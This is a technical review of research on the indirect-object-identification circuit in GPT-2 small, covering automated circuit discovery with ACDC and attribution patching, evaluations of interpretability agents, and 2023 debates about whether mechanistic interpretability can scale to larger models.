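*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) looks for circuits specific to particular prompts. It used 15 templates in both name orders and found several circuits for IOI, whereas the original study described one.

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested whether a circuit found on one form of a task still works on another. They made seven versions of IOI that varied in complexity (such as two people or three), syntax (such as active or passive) or the kind of name (such as ordinary names or single letters). For each version, they used an automatic method to rank the model's connections on 600 sentences, kept the top 5%, and tested the resulting circuit on 200 new sentences.

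They counted a transfer as a failure if the imported circuit recovered less of the model's logit difference than the version's own circuit did, by more than sampling noise could explain. They compared only versions that differed in the same respect, which gave seven pairs for IOI:

| Model | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 0 | 6 | 1 |
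| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 4 | 1 |

No pair of circuits in GPT-2 small was fully interchangeable. But on the simpler task of continuing a repeated sequence, every pair transferred both ways in all three models.

A one-way transfer is ambiguous, because the circuit for the harder version may contain everything the easier version needs. The model could then be using one mechanism with optional extras, much as the Redwood team had expected. The single pair in which neither circuit transferred is better evidence for separate mechanisms, but any drop larger than sampling noise counted as a failure, so some failures may be small. The overlap between circuits does not clearly distinguish the cases either. Across all the tasks and models, the median overlap (where 1 means identical) was 0.45 for pairs where neither circuit transferred, 0.55 where one did and 0.54 where both did.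 Rai and colleagues transferred circuits found by their own method, so these results don't directly test the 26 heads.

Another experiment is more worrying for the original method. They mixed two unrelated tasks, addition and remembering which object is in which box, and searched for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B that would cover both. On a scale where 1 matches the full model and 0 is no better than an empty circuit, the addition circuit scored −0.17 on the box task and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition, so the two mechanisms are clearly different. Yet the circuit found from the mixture scored 0.92 on addition, the same as the addition circuit, and 0.70 on the box task, compared with 0.60 for the box circuit.

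A search over mixed examples can therefore merge two mechanisms into one circuit, and that circuit can still score well. Wang and colleagues averaged over 15 templates and two name orders, so their 87% faithfulness doesn't rule out that the 26 heads combine several partly different circuits.

Rai and colleagues suggest grouping sentences by which connections matter for each one, then searching for a circuit in each group. They tested this in GPT-2 small on a mix of IOI sentences and repeated sequences. The method separated the two tasks perfectly and split the IOI sentences into four groups, which partly matched the two-person, three-person and single-letter versions. For subtler differences it was not consistently better than random grouping, so it is more useful for generating hypotheses than for testing them.

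### How often GPT-2 small gets it wrong

The original paper reports that GPT-2 small succeeds on 99.3% of IOI sentences. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) reports 79.7% (239 of 300) for the same model. Most of the difference comes from how the two papers define success.

Wang and colleagues compared only the logits of "Mary" and "John". Moghadasi and Ghaderi had the model generate the next few tokens, always choosing the most probable one, and required the first word to be the correct name. Suppose the model gives "the" a probability of 40%, "Mary" 30% and "John" 1%. This is a success by the original measure but a failure by the 2026 one. Such cases must be fairly common, since the correct name had a mean probability of only 49% in the original data.

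Moghadasi and Ghaderi say their 79.7% is within the range the original paper reports, but that paper gives no accuracy on the stricter measure.

They also found that the failures were concentrated on sentences in which someone gives away "the keys". GPT-2 small failed on 42 of these 45 sentences (93.3%), and on only 19 of the other 255 (7.5%). In five random samples, the failure rate for keys was between 75% and 93.3%. An automatic labelling system associates the most active feature on the failed sentences with cryptographic keys, so they first suspected that the model was confusing two senses of the word. But accuracy on the keys sentences fell from 6.7% to 4.4% when they removed that feature.

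A simpler explanation may be that GPT-2 small often predicts "the" instead of the wrong name, because "the keys to the" is a very common phrase, as in "the keys to the car". The original explanation does not cover that kind of failure.

### Whether the circuit makes the model's mistakes

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, kept the original two-name scoring and looked at the sentences that GPT-2 small gets wrong. They found 884 in a set of 100,000, close to the original error rate of 0.7%. An explanation of how the model chooses between names should also cover these errors, so the circuit should prefer the wrong name in the same sentences.

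The explanation mostly does not hold for other sentences. With average outputs in place of the heads outside the circuit, the circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the sentences that the model gets right, but on only 15.2% of those it gets wrong. On the rest of the model's errors, the circuit gave the correct answer.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the circuit disagreed with the model on these errors only because they were close calls, which a small inaccuracy in the circuit could tip the other way. They paired each error with a correct answer that the model had given by a similarly narrow margin. The circuit agreed with 94.9% of the narrow successes but only 14.8% of the narrow errors. So beyond any imprecision, the circuit leans systematically towards the right answer and lacks whatever causes the model's errors.

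These figures also depend on what replaces the missing heads' outputs. When the replacements came from another sentence instead of an average, the circuit reproduced 40.6% of the errors, but its agreement on the successes fell to 91.2%.

The researchers then searched for the missing parts among 3,574 candidates, each a head at a particular position in the sentence, and added 63 to the circuit. On 26,000 new sentences, including 225 errors, the enlarged circuit reproduced 75.1% of the errors, up from 14.2%. Its agreement on the successes fell slightly, from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of a similar kind reproduced a median of 29.3% of the errors, and biasing the original circuit towards the repeated name reproduced 20.4%, so the selected heads seem to carry relevant information.

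The model's errors are so rare that this large improvement hardly changes the average. With the additions, the circuit reproduced 137 more of the model's errors but 106 fewer of its successes, which raised overall agreement with the model from about 98.6% to 98.7%. Any test that scores a circuit by its average over all sentences will therefore barely measure whether the circuit explains the model's mistakes.

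However, the additions make the explanation much larger. The original circuit has 26 heads, each at one position, and the new total is 89.

Zhang and colleagues traced two routes by which the additions produce the 137 recovered errors. The more important one runs through the S-Inhibition Heads. When they took only the change in what these heads read from the second "John" and passed it to the name-moving heads of the original circuit, the circuit reproduced the model's error in 120 of the 137 cases.

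The object contributes to many of these errors. In one example, Courtney gives a bone to Sara, and GPT-2 small wrongly ranks "Courtney" above "Sara". The researchers replaced what the added heads had read from the object with what they would have read from the word "snack", leaving the rest of the sentence unchanged. This corrected 107 of the 137 errors. When they repeated the swap but held the S-Inhibition Heads at their outputs from before it, 68 of those corrections disappeared. Much of the object's influence therefore passes through heads that were already in the circuit, but some must take another path.

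The Redwood team had guessed something quite close to this in 2022, using a bone as its example. But the team expected the object to affect whether the recipient was a person or a dog, whereas here it affects which of two people the model chooses. Zhang and colleagues could not say why a word like "bone" has this effect.

The other route starts in the first layer, where five heads alter how the model represents the correct name. The Name Mover Heads then become less likely to retrieve that name, and the Negative Name Mover Heads, which lower its score, become more likely to retrieve it. This change alone reproduced 35 of the 137 errors. The 2022 circuit already included two of the five heads, 0.1 and 0.10, as Duplicate Token Heads, but only at the second "John", so the original tests switched them off at "Mary".

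## What the work cost and how much of it was automated

Zhang and colleagues found the heads missing from the circuit by having a program search 3,574 candidates. The Redwood team also ran its experiments in code in 2022, but people chose each one after looking at the results of the last.

### Time and people

Neither the paper by Wang and colleagues nor the team's companion post, *Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object Identification*, says how long the IOI analysis took in total, though writers often repeat that it took months. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris and Greenblatt discuss the history of Redwood's interpretability work at some length, but they don't say how long this project lasted or how many people worked on it full time.

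Shlegeris, one of the paper's five authors, recalls that by December 2022 Redwood had been working on mechanistic interpretability for about a year. The preprint came out in November 2022, so the project can't have lasted much more than eleven months. "Months" is probably right, but it could mean anywhere from three to ten.

The number of authors is also a poor measure of the labour. Shlegeris credits Wang with coming up with the paper, and describes his role as telling Wang to find "the biggest circuit ever". Bau Lab's *Circuit Discovery*, a page of teaching material, lists Wang as a Harvard freshman who did the work at Redwood, Shlegeris as Redwood's chief technology officer and Steinhardt as an assistant professor at Berkeley, so at least two of the five authors presumably had a lot of other work. People outside the author list contributed too. Nanda wrote EasyTransformer, the library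 the team extended for its experiments, and another researcher helped answer the conference reviewers.

The only task with a published time is the search for sentences that would fool the model, which took one author an hour. The team also skipped some checks on the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads for lack of time, so a finished explanation would have taken longer. On the web page for Nanda's interview with three of the authors, Variengien lists follow-up projects and rates their difficulty. He thought explaining the Previous Token Head 4.11 down to its parameters would be "quite tractable", and working out what the MLPs do would be "quite broad and hard".

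Redwood Research soon tried to spread this kind of work over more people. In the winter of 2022–23 it ran REMIX, a month-long programme in which a larger group looked for explanations of other behaviours in parallel. Redwood wrote that a big obstacle to working this way had been the lack of a clear standard of evidence, without which it expected unreliable results. It hoped causal scrubbing would provide that standard. The programme's length suggests that Redwood thought newcomers could make useful progress in a month once the tools and methods existed.

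Even an exact figure for the effort spent on IOI would be a poor guide to the effort needed to explain other behaviours, because the team had picked an easy one. At Redwood, Greenblatt tried to explain a harder one, how small language models choose between "is" and "was", because that choice has a relatively large effect on a model's overall accuracy. He read a great deal of web text and found many small rules, and corrections to those rules, that were hard to write down. Most of that work was never published. IOI is the case that someone finished, which is another reason it understates the effort that harder behaviours require.

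### Which steps needed judgement

Conmy, the third author of the IOI paper, began trying to automate the method as soon as the paper was done. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) first describes how researchers had been finding circuits by hand. The first four rows of the table follow that description, and the last row adds the tests of the finished circuit.

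| Step | What the IOI team did | Who or what can do it now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choose a behaviour, sentences and a score | Picked IOI, wrote 15 templates, used the logit difference | People |
| Choose the units | Attention heads at particular words | People |
| Find the components | Path patching, backwards from the logits | Search algorithms |
| Interpret each component | Attention patterns, copy scores, altered sentences | AI agents, with mixed results |
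| Validate the whole | Faithfulness, completeness, minimality | Programs compute the scores, but people choose the tests |

The search was the obvious step to automate because it repeats one experiment many times, and Conmy and colleagues call it the time-consuming step. But choosing the task, which the companion post describes as "a large part of this work", is much harder to automate.

The steps also depend on one another. The team caught its early mistake with the reference sentences only because it already suspected what the repetition-detecting heads did. A program given the same sentences would have omitted those heads without warning.

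### How ACDC works

Conmy described an early prototype in *Automatic patching for discovering circuits*. It started at the last word and added any connection whose replacement changed the logit difference by more than 7%. On IOI, it found Name Mover Heads, one S-Inhibition Head (8.6) and the route from Previous Token Head 4.11 to Induction Head 5.5. These form a reasonable outline of the circuit but leave out most of its heads.

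The published algorithm, Automatic Circuit DisCovery or ACDC, works by removal instead:

1. Draw the model as a graph of heads, MLPs and the connections between them. At the start, the "circuit" is the whole graph.
2. Run the model on partner sentences that lack the behaviour, and store every component's output. For IOI these are the three-name sentences.
3. Start at the model's output and take one connection leading into it. Replace the signal on that connection with the stored one, and run the model on the original sentences.
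4. If the predictions have moved away from the full model's by less than a threshold τ, delete the connection for good. Otherwise put it back.
5. Do the same for every other connection into that component, then move back through the network to the input.

In symbols, where G is the full model, H the circuit so far and H_new the circuit without the connection under test, ACDC deletes the connection if

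D_KL(G‖H_new) − D_KL(G‖H) < τ

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical. A person still has to choose the sentences, the graph and τ.

ACDC compares each deletion with the already reduced circuit, so small losses can add up. Conmy illustrated the prototype's weakness with a model in which five heads each add 1 to the output. With a threshold of 2, no head matters enough on its own, and the prototype finds nothing. The published rule has the same trouble if the measure is simply the output. Deleting the first head lowers the output from 5 to 4, deleting the next lowers it to 3, and so on down to zero, with every step below the threshold. (The divergence tends to rise faster as errors build up, so in practice ACDC might stop before the end.)

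ACDC also tends to keep only one input to each of the OR gates that Chen and colleagues described, which is a concern for IOI because the circuit has backup heads. It tests later layers first, so the input it keeps depends on the order of testing rather than on which head the model normally uses.

### What ACDC found

For their main IOI example, Conmy and colleagues used 50 sentences from a single template and a threshold of 0.0575. The run took eight minutes on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. It kept nine heads, all on the 2022 list, and those nine were enough to do the task.

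That is a very good result for eight minutes, but 17 of the 26 heads are missing. The nine that were found include Name Movers and S-Inhibition Heads. Conmy and colleagues contradict themselves about the Previous Token Heads, since they include them among the nine in one passage of the appendix and exclude them in the next. The Negative Name Mover Heads are definitely absent.

When the search tried to keep the logit difference high, ACDC found no negative heads at any threshold, because removing a head that works against the right name raises the logit difference and so counts as an improvement. The divergence counts a change in either direction, so negative heads can survive, but only if the threshold is low enough. At a threshold of 0.00398, about a fourteenth of the original setting, ACDC kept 443 of 32,923 connections. The heads they linked included both negative heads, the Previous Token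 Heads and many heads that are not on the 2022 list, such as 9.2 and 11.11.

Some of the extra heads may belong to the mechanism, since the published circuit is incomplete. Without the published list of heads, a researcher would have had no obvious way to tell which threshold gave the better circuit.

The eight minutes also cover only one run on a simplified graph of about 11,600 connections, in which each head has a single input. Separating the inputs to each head's queries, keys and values raises the count to 32,923. Some runs that kept more than a tenth of the connections took several hours, and a researcher who tries many thresholds needs a separate run for each.

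Conmy and colleagues also tested ACDC on the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 small should continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had already worked out a circuit for this by hand. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which were in the hand-made circuit, and they covered all five of its component types.

ACDC recovered about 26% of the 262 connections in the hand-made circuit, as Conmy and colleagues reconstructed it. It found the circuit's outline and added no false connections, which is useful for someone starting work on a new task, but it did not reproduce the whole analysis.

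ACDC did better than people in at least one case. Two researchers had found eight heads that complete variable descriptions in Python code, in a four-layer attention-only model. With all 464 connections between them, those heads gave a logit difference of −0.62, compared with 0.48 for the full model. ACDC found a circuit with 98 connections that scored 0.32. A different run found a head that the researchers had later added to their circuit to improve its performance.

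### Replacing thousands of runs with three

ACDC needs a separate run of the model for each connection it tests. According to the notes for Conmy's interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, the computation grows quadratically with the number of nodes. A model with ten times as many heads therefore has about a hundred times as many connections to test, and each run also takes longer.

Attribution patching avoids most of this by estimating the effects. It uses the gradient, which gives the rate at which the score F would change if a component's output C changed slightly. For an original sentence x and a partner sentence x′, the estimate is

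change in F ≈ (C(x′) − C(x)) · ∂F/∂C

Running the model once on each sentence gives the two outputs. A single backward pass, the same calculation used in training, gives the gradients for every component at once. These three passes replace what could be more than 30,000.

The estimate assumes that the effect of a change grows in proportion to its size, which can be badly wrong. Suppose a head sends a signal of 3 to a later component whose output can't go above 1. Reducing the 3 slightly changes nothing, so the gradient is zero and the head is estimated to have no effect. But replacing the 3 with 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. A fast approximation also lost accuracy on IOI, where it dropped some of the S-Inhibition Heads from small circuits.

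Conmy and colleagues included in their comparison a close relative of attribution patching that ranks components by the size of this estimate, ignoring its sign. They scored each method by how well it separated the connections in the hand-made circuit from the rest, across all thresholds. A perfect score is 1, and guessing gives about 0.5.

| Task | Quantity the search used | ACDC | Gradient estimate |
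| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IOI | Divergence | 0.869 | 0.789 |
| IOI | Logit difference | 0.589 | 0.836 |
| Greater-Than | Divergence | 0.853 | 0.693 |
| Greater-Than | Probability difference | 0.461 | 0.706 |

ACDC is better when it uses the divergence and much worse when it uses the task's own score. The run that found 68 correct connections on Greater-Than used the probability difference. With that metric, ACDC does no better than guessing when scored over all thresholds, so the result seems to depend heavily on a well-chosen threshold. The gradient method is more consistent and takes far less compute, and by October 2023 Conmy had co-written a paper arguing that attribution patching outperforms ACDC.

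These scores measure agreement with an answer key made by people, who may be wrong. To build the IOI key, Conmy and colleagues connected every head in one class to every head in the next, which gave 1,041 connections. That circuit reached a logit difference of 3.24 on their sentences, 79% of the model's 4.11. A method could score lower for leaving out a useless connection that the key included.

Conmy and colleagues therefore also used a control that doesn't need a known circuit to compare against. They scrambled the model's weights and ran each method on the result, which has no real circuit to find. All the methods reproduced the trained model better than the scrambled one. But the gradient method also made some progress on the scrambled model, which suggests it is somewhat more prone to finding circuits that don't exist.

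More recent methods try to judge all the components together. Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, mix noise into every component's output:

new output = λ × normal output + (1 − λ) × noise

An optimiser adjusts all the λs at once to keep the model's predictions the same while letting through as little information as possible. The components that end up with the highest λs form the circuit. Bian and colleagues report that this method finds smaller and more faithful circuits than earlier methods on both IOI and Greater-Than.

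They also present it as an advantage that nobody has to design partner sentences, but this could be a drawback for IOI. The noise is centred on each component's average output over the batch of sentences. If the batch contains only IOI sentences, the method could repeat the Redwood team's early mistake and undervalue the heads that detect repetition.

### AI agents as analysts

All these algorithms return a list of heads or connections, and someone still has to work out what each head does. Conmy had named this as a limitation of his prototype, which also couldn't group heads that did the same job.

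*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes an attempt to automate the interpretation of a circuit's heads. The researchers gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 a list of the heads and 20 example sentences. For each head, the agent could look at attention patterns, swap activations between sentences, and convert the model's internal states into predicted words. In each round, it read the latest results, wrote three to five hypotheses, and chose the next experiments. Claude then sorted the heads into groups based on the agent's descriptions.

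The IOI test covered 18 heads in six classes, the 2022 list without the eight backup heads. The agent therefore didn't have to search for the heads, and the most confusing class had been removed. The study's other five circuits also came from earlier work, including one for IOI in another small model. Over the whole study the agent made 6,382 tool calls, an average of 14.2 for each analysis of a component.

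Some of its experiments were sensible. It wrote "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to" to test whether a head was specific to sentences about giving. It also replaced the people with a company and a client to test whether the head depended on human names.

A second language model, GPT-5, judged how well the descriptions matched the published ones. The agent did fairly well but did not consistently match the human analyses. A much simpler system did about as well by giving Claude a fixed set of experimental results in one prompt and asking for an interpretation, without letting it run more experiments. By this measure, the agent's freedom to design experiments had added little.

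Grading against the answer key may have undercounted the agent's successes. An earlier study of IOI in Pythia-160M had labelled head 2.6 a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently support this. The researchers checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time, so the agent had good reason to disagree with the published label.

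Agents can also fail in more basic ways. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker describes an agent that worked on an IOI-style problem without trying to run any real code and did not seem to understand what validation meant. Opus 4.1 dates from 2025, and newer models may well do better on both counts.

### When the agent already knows the answer

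Claude Opus 4.1, which ran the agent, reproduced much of the IOI circuit from memory. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of prior knowledge of the circuit, so both models' training data probably included it.

Claude could largely recite the circuit, but this was easy to miss. It did not mention recognising the task during its analyses, and most of its explanations avoided the original paper's vocabulary, although the simpler system described head 9.9 as a "name mover". The systems also made mistakes despite Claude's knowledge of the circuit, so an imperfect answer doesn't prove that a model worked it out from the evidence.

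To separate memory from reasoning, the researchers mixed each set of experimental results with a shuffled version of itself in different proportions. If Claude were only remembering, this should have made little difference. Accuracy held up well until the shuffled version made up about 70% of the mixture, then fell substantially for both systems.

So memory alone doesn't explain the performance. But the long stretch with little decline is ambiguous, because Claude could have been relying on memory or still detecting the real pattern through the noise. A cleaner test would use a circuit that nobody had published when Claude was trained.

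Even that would not rule out lucky guesses. For another task, tracking which object is in which box, Claude did not say that it knew the published circuit, yet it guessed a similar algorithm without running any experiments. Researchers have mostly explained behaviours that have a short, natural solution, so a model with broad knowledge can often infer the likely answer.

The researchers also tried a measure that doesn't use the published explanations. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. They swapped every pair of heads, once for the weights that decide where a head attends and once for the weights that decide what it copies. They then checked whether the heads in each group were more interchangeable with one another than with heads in other groups. Scores run from −1 to 1, and higher is better.

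| Grouping of the IOI heads | Average score | Best run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | −0.28 | |
| Simpler system | −0.08 | 0.21 |
| Agent | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Wang and colleagues' classes | 0.21 | |

The human classes did clearly better than the average automated grouping, which also gives the 2022 analysis some independent support. But this measure can't detect memorisation either, because a model that reproduced the published classes perfectly from memory would also score 0.21, the same as the simpler system's best run.

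The FAR.AI talk describes a test of whether an agent's findings make it better at predicting what a model will do in a new setting, which is harder to pass from memory. On IOI, the agent would have to predict results that are not in the 2022 paper, such as which sentences about bones GPT-2 small gets wrong.

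## How writers in 2023 used the result on both sides

People were drawing conclusions from the IOI circuit well before anyone had automated much of the work behind it. Some thought it showed that researchers could eventually explain large models, while others thought it showed how little researchers could explain even with great effort.

Most of the people in this argument knew the result well. Wang and colleagues thank Neel Nanda, Ryan Greenblatt and Stephen Casper for feedback on the paper, and all three later argued about what this kind of work could achieve. Buck Shlegeris, one of the paper's five authors, became one of the harsher critics.

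### What the optimists claimed

The paper's abstract says the circuit is evidence that a mechanistic understanding of large models "is feasible". This could mean that such an understanding is possible at all, because models contain mechanisms that a person can follow, or that researchers could achieve it with the time and money they are likely to have. The circuit is fairly good evidence for the first claim, at least for one behaviour in one small model. It is much weaker evidence for the second, because the team had picked an easy behaviour.

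The team looked briefly at GPT-2 medium, the next size up. There too, only a few heads had a large direct effect on the logits. But some of those heads did not attend to either name, which the team took as a sign that the larger model does something more complex. They left scaling up the method as a future challenge.

Nanda was more enthusiastic. In November 2022, when he published his video walkthrough of the paper with three of its authors, he called the circuit "maybe the third example of a well understood circuit in a real model". This was high praise, but it also implies that few circuits in real models were well understood at the time.

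In an interview published on 4 February 2023, Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, asked Nanda how far findings from small models would carry over to much larger ones. Nanda said he was confused about this too, and that there wasn't much data. The main data he cited was about induction heads, which he and his colleagues had found in two-layer models and then in every transformer they checked, up to about 13 billion parameters. That is encouraging, but it concerns a single type of head, which is much smaller than a whole circuit like the one for IOI.

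Nanda told Filan that he would consider checking one system for signs of misalignment reasonably useful even if it took two years and a huge amount of labour. He said it would be more useful to be able to tell within a day whether a system was deceptive.

His goal in a talk, *Concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability*, was even more modest. He wanted his first case study to convince the audience that understanding the algorithms a model has learned is at least somewhat possible in theory. He used his own work on grokking, where a network suddenly starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training examples, in a one-layer transformer that learned modular addition. A tiny model makes this point better than GPT-2 small because researchers can explain nearly all of it. The IOI result shows that the approach also works, up to a point, in a model that nobody trained to be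 studied.

### Evidence that fits both predictions

In an online discussion of Nanda's walkthrough, a commenter told him that researchers should expect to succeed on things like IOI even if they will never be able to tell whether a future AI is deceiving them. Someone, presumably Nanda, conceded in reply that all the data so far fitted two predictions equally well, that the method would scale up to detecting deception in some future GPT and that it would work on easy problems but fail completely on hard ones. The same person still counted the IOI result as evidence that the method would work really well.

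This sounds like a contradiction, but it doesn't have to be. Suppose that before the paper came out, someone had assigned these probabilities:

- 20% that the method works on hard and easy behaviours,
- 40% that it works only on easy ones,
- 40% that it fails even on easy ones in a real model.

The IOI result more or less rules out the last possibility. The other two keep their ratio of one to two but now have to add up to 100%, so they rise to 33% and 67%. Success on hard problems is now more likely, even though the result doesn't help distinguish it from failure on hard problems.

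How much the result should have changed anyone's views depends on how seriously they had taken the last possibility. The commenter thought most of that change should have come long before, when neuroscientists worked out the circuits that toads use to detect prey.

The commenter also wrote that it would be strong evidence that the approach scales if researchers could explain a wider and wider range of examples with less and less additional work, and evidence against it if each new behaviour turned out to be an unrelated problem. This seems like the right test, but a single circuit can't settle it, because the test compares the work needed for later explanations with the work needed for earlier ones.

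### Casper on easy tasks and expert labour

Casper criticized the IOI result in February 2023, in a twelve-part series on interpretability, though less harshly than most of the other well-known studies he discussed. He agreed that GPT-2 small is not a toy model, and he praised the knockout tests. But he thought the team had cherry-picked the task, and his example about the roller skates showed that the three-step algorithm does not cover indirect objects in general.

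He also objected that the problems in these studies had trivial solutions. Anyone can write a three-line rule for IOI, so researchers have a hypothesis before they look inside the model. Engineers use neural networks for problems where nobody can write such a rule. If the dangerous failures of advanced systems come from mechanisms nobody would guess, success on IOI is a poor guide to whether researchers could find them.

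This objection is serious, but the IOI work is a partial counterexample. The three-step rule was easy to guess, but the team's experiments also found parts of the circuit that were not, including the heads that push against the right answer, the backup heads and the position signal. Those parts took the longest to explain, however, and the explanations are still incomplete.

Casper complained that the papers gave no details about how researchers chose the tasks, so some of the results might in effect be p-hacked, meaning that researchers tried many tasks and published the ones that worked. This is a little unfair to the IOI team. Their paper gives two reasons for choosing the task, that it is linguistically meaningful and that it has an interpretable solution. Their companion post also acknowledges that they chose a task that was likely to be easy to interpret, although acknowledging this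 selection effect does not remove it.

Casper also wondered whether an effect found in earlier research could explain the IOI result. That research had shown that deleting the right weights from a random network can make it perform a task, without training the weights that remain. A search for a small subnetwork that does IOI might therefore succeed even if the subnetwork has little to do with how the model normally works.

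The Previous Token Heads attend to the previous token even in random text, and the Name Movers' matrices copy names in general. Selecting heads for their IOI score would not by itself produce either result, though it would be a good explanation if the faithfulness score were the only evidence for the circuit.

His other main complaint was that researchers were solving convenient problems in one of the least scalable ways possible, with large amounts of work by human experts. He thought the hard part was coming up with hypotheses about what the components do, and that automating this was the only kind of mechanistic interpretability the AI safety community should prioritise.

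A reader replied that full automation was too high a bar, given how useful human thinking is, and suggested asking instead how much human labour grows with the size of the network. If it stayed constant, or grew only with the logarithm of the size, people could remain involved. This is a better question, because a method can require a lot of expert labour on a small model and still scale well.

### A diagram and a three-hour video

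In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (17 August 2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie used the IOI circuit as an example of how hard reverse engineering is. He taught AI safety courses and regretted having steered many students towards interpretability. He thanked Casper, Nanda and Variengien for feedback on the post and warned readers that he had erred on the side of overstating his claims.

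*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* reproduces the circuit diagram and says that readers do not need to understand it. It argues that understanding the full circuit and the method would require a three-hour video, and would explain only a single token in GPT-2 small, with many simplifications. Readers would learn why the model prefers "Mary" to "John", but not why it considers either name in the first place. These points are accurate, and the last follows from using the logit difference as the measure.

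The three hours are less damning than they sound, because they measure how long it takes to learn an explanation that someone else has already found. If GPT-2 small had a thousand such behaviours, the videos would last 3,000 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time viewing, which is a lot for one person but not much for a research team. It matters more how long each explanation takes to find and how many explanations a model needs, neither of which can be inferred from the length of a video.

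Next to the IOI diagram, Charbel-Raphaël put a diagram of induction heads in a two-layer model. Redwood's researchers had refined their hypothesis about those heads four times and could restore 86% of the loss, meaning the model's predictive performance. He called both cases toy examples and found it concerning that they were already so difficult. (Casper had explicitly exempted GPT-2 small from being a toy.)

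He also asked what a finished explanation of GPT-4 would look like:

- It could be a program, such as annotated C++ code that does what GPT-4 does. He thought that anyone who could write this would already be past human-level intelligence, and that the code would be dangerous because people, or the AI itself, could use it to build better systems.
- It could be a description in plain language, but he did not see whether it should cover each token, each sentence or each paragraph.
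- It could be a map of the model's abilities, including dangerous ones such as hacking. But ordinary tests of behaviour already reveal those.
- It could be a graph of circuits like the IOI diagram, which he found overwhelming and very limited.

This objection differs from saying that the work would take too long, because even an unlimited budget would not help if nobody knew what the result should be. He made a similar point about deception, the problem that many interpretability researchers most wanted to solve. He did not see how reverse-engineering a circuit such as the one for IOI would help anyone find out whether a model is deceptive.

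Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, strongly disagreed in a comment included in the Alignment Forum's copy of the post. He thought this was the wrong way to reason about new science, because people usually can't foresee what a breakthrough will make possible. Nobody could have described the uses of electricity before knowing what it was, and Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy by its practical benefits. Ngo considered interpretability the best bet for a principled understanding of deep learning, which he thought was reason enough to recommend it. But he agreed that too many junior researchers were probably working on it. The post had reported that 14 of 16 projects at the end of one training programme that June were about interpretability.

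Ngo does not dispute that the IOI analysis was laborious or narrow, but replies that this is not a good reason to stop. This is a convincing defence of research in general, but it would also defend a line of research that was never going to work. The argument is much more useful when combined with a way to tell whether the research is making progress.

In a later review of his own post, Charbel-Raphaël said he had become more optimistic about interpretability, mainly because of sparse autoencoders and methods that steer a model by changing its internal activity. But he thought reverse engineering had made little progress, and cited as evidence that IOI "remains roughly the SOTA" (state of the art) among interesting circuits in language models.

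### How much an explanation has to recover

The most quantitative argument took place in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), a dialogue published on 1 December and moderated by Oliver Habryka. The sceptics were Greenblatt and Shlegeris, who had both done this kind of research at Redwood.

Shlegeris and Greenblatt wanted to judge an explanation by how much of a model's performance it recovers. The researcher replaces part of the model with what the explanation predicts and measures the loss on ordinary text. The baseline is the loss after replacing that part with its average output:

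share recovered = (baseline loss − loss with explanation) / (baseline loss − model's loss)

Shlegeris pointed out that GPT-2 small is already most of the way from such a crude baseline to GPT-4. An explanation of GPT-4 could therefore score high on this scale without covering anything that makes GPT-4 smarter than GPT-2 small, which is presumably what matters for safety.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the baseline loss is 7, GPT-2 small's loss is 3 and GPT-4's is 2. Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-2 small would then "recover" (7 − 3)/(7 − 2), or 80%, of the loss. An explanation would have to score above 80% before it captured anything that GPT-2 small lacks.

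Nanda asked whether they could instead measure the share of the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-4 that an explanation covers. Shlegeris replied that this only rescales the same quantity. With the invented numbers, an explanation that scores 98% on the original scale has a loss of 2.1, which is 90% of the way from GPT-2 small's loss to GPT-4's. The new number is easier to interpret, but someone still has to decide what score is high enough.

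Greenblatt thought an explanation should recover about 99% of a model's performance, a figure he called napkin math. By his rough estimate, an explanation that recovers less than 98% would leave GPT-4 performing like GPT-3.5. He worried that at 90%, researchers would only be explaining things that never posed a safety concern. Shlegeris thought explanations might need "many nines of reliability".

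The IOI paper's 87% does not belong on this scale because it is a share of a logit difference on sentences from 15 templates, whereas Greenblatt was talking about loss on all kinds of text. An explanation of IOI that scored 100% would still recover almost none of GPT-2 small's overall performance, because such sentences make up so little of all text.

When Shlegeris and Greenblatt pressed Nanda for an explanation that holds on all kinds of text, his best example was one of the circuit's heads, 10.7, out of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small. The IOI team had labelled it a Negative Name Mover, and McDougall and colleagues had since explained it as copy suppression. Nanda said the copy suppression explanation recovered about 77% of what the head does, or 30–40% with a more specific account of what determines where the head attends. Shlegeris replied that 30–40% was not a complete explanation.

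Nanda called Greenblatt's point about GPT-3.5 compelling, but he did not accept the 99% standard. He argued that GPT-4 gets certain crucial things right that GPT-3.5 gets wrong, rather than being 1% better everywhere, and that researchers could focus on those things. He also thought that the test itself causes some of the missing performance, because any replacement gives the rest of the model somewhat unusual inputs. Shlegeris did not see why the error couldn't mean that the explanation was wrong.

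The IOI results in *Optimal Ablation for Interpretability* partly support Nanda on this last point, because much of the damage came from the choice of replacement. But they do not show that a typical explanation would get close to 99% with a perfect test.

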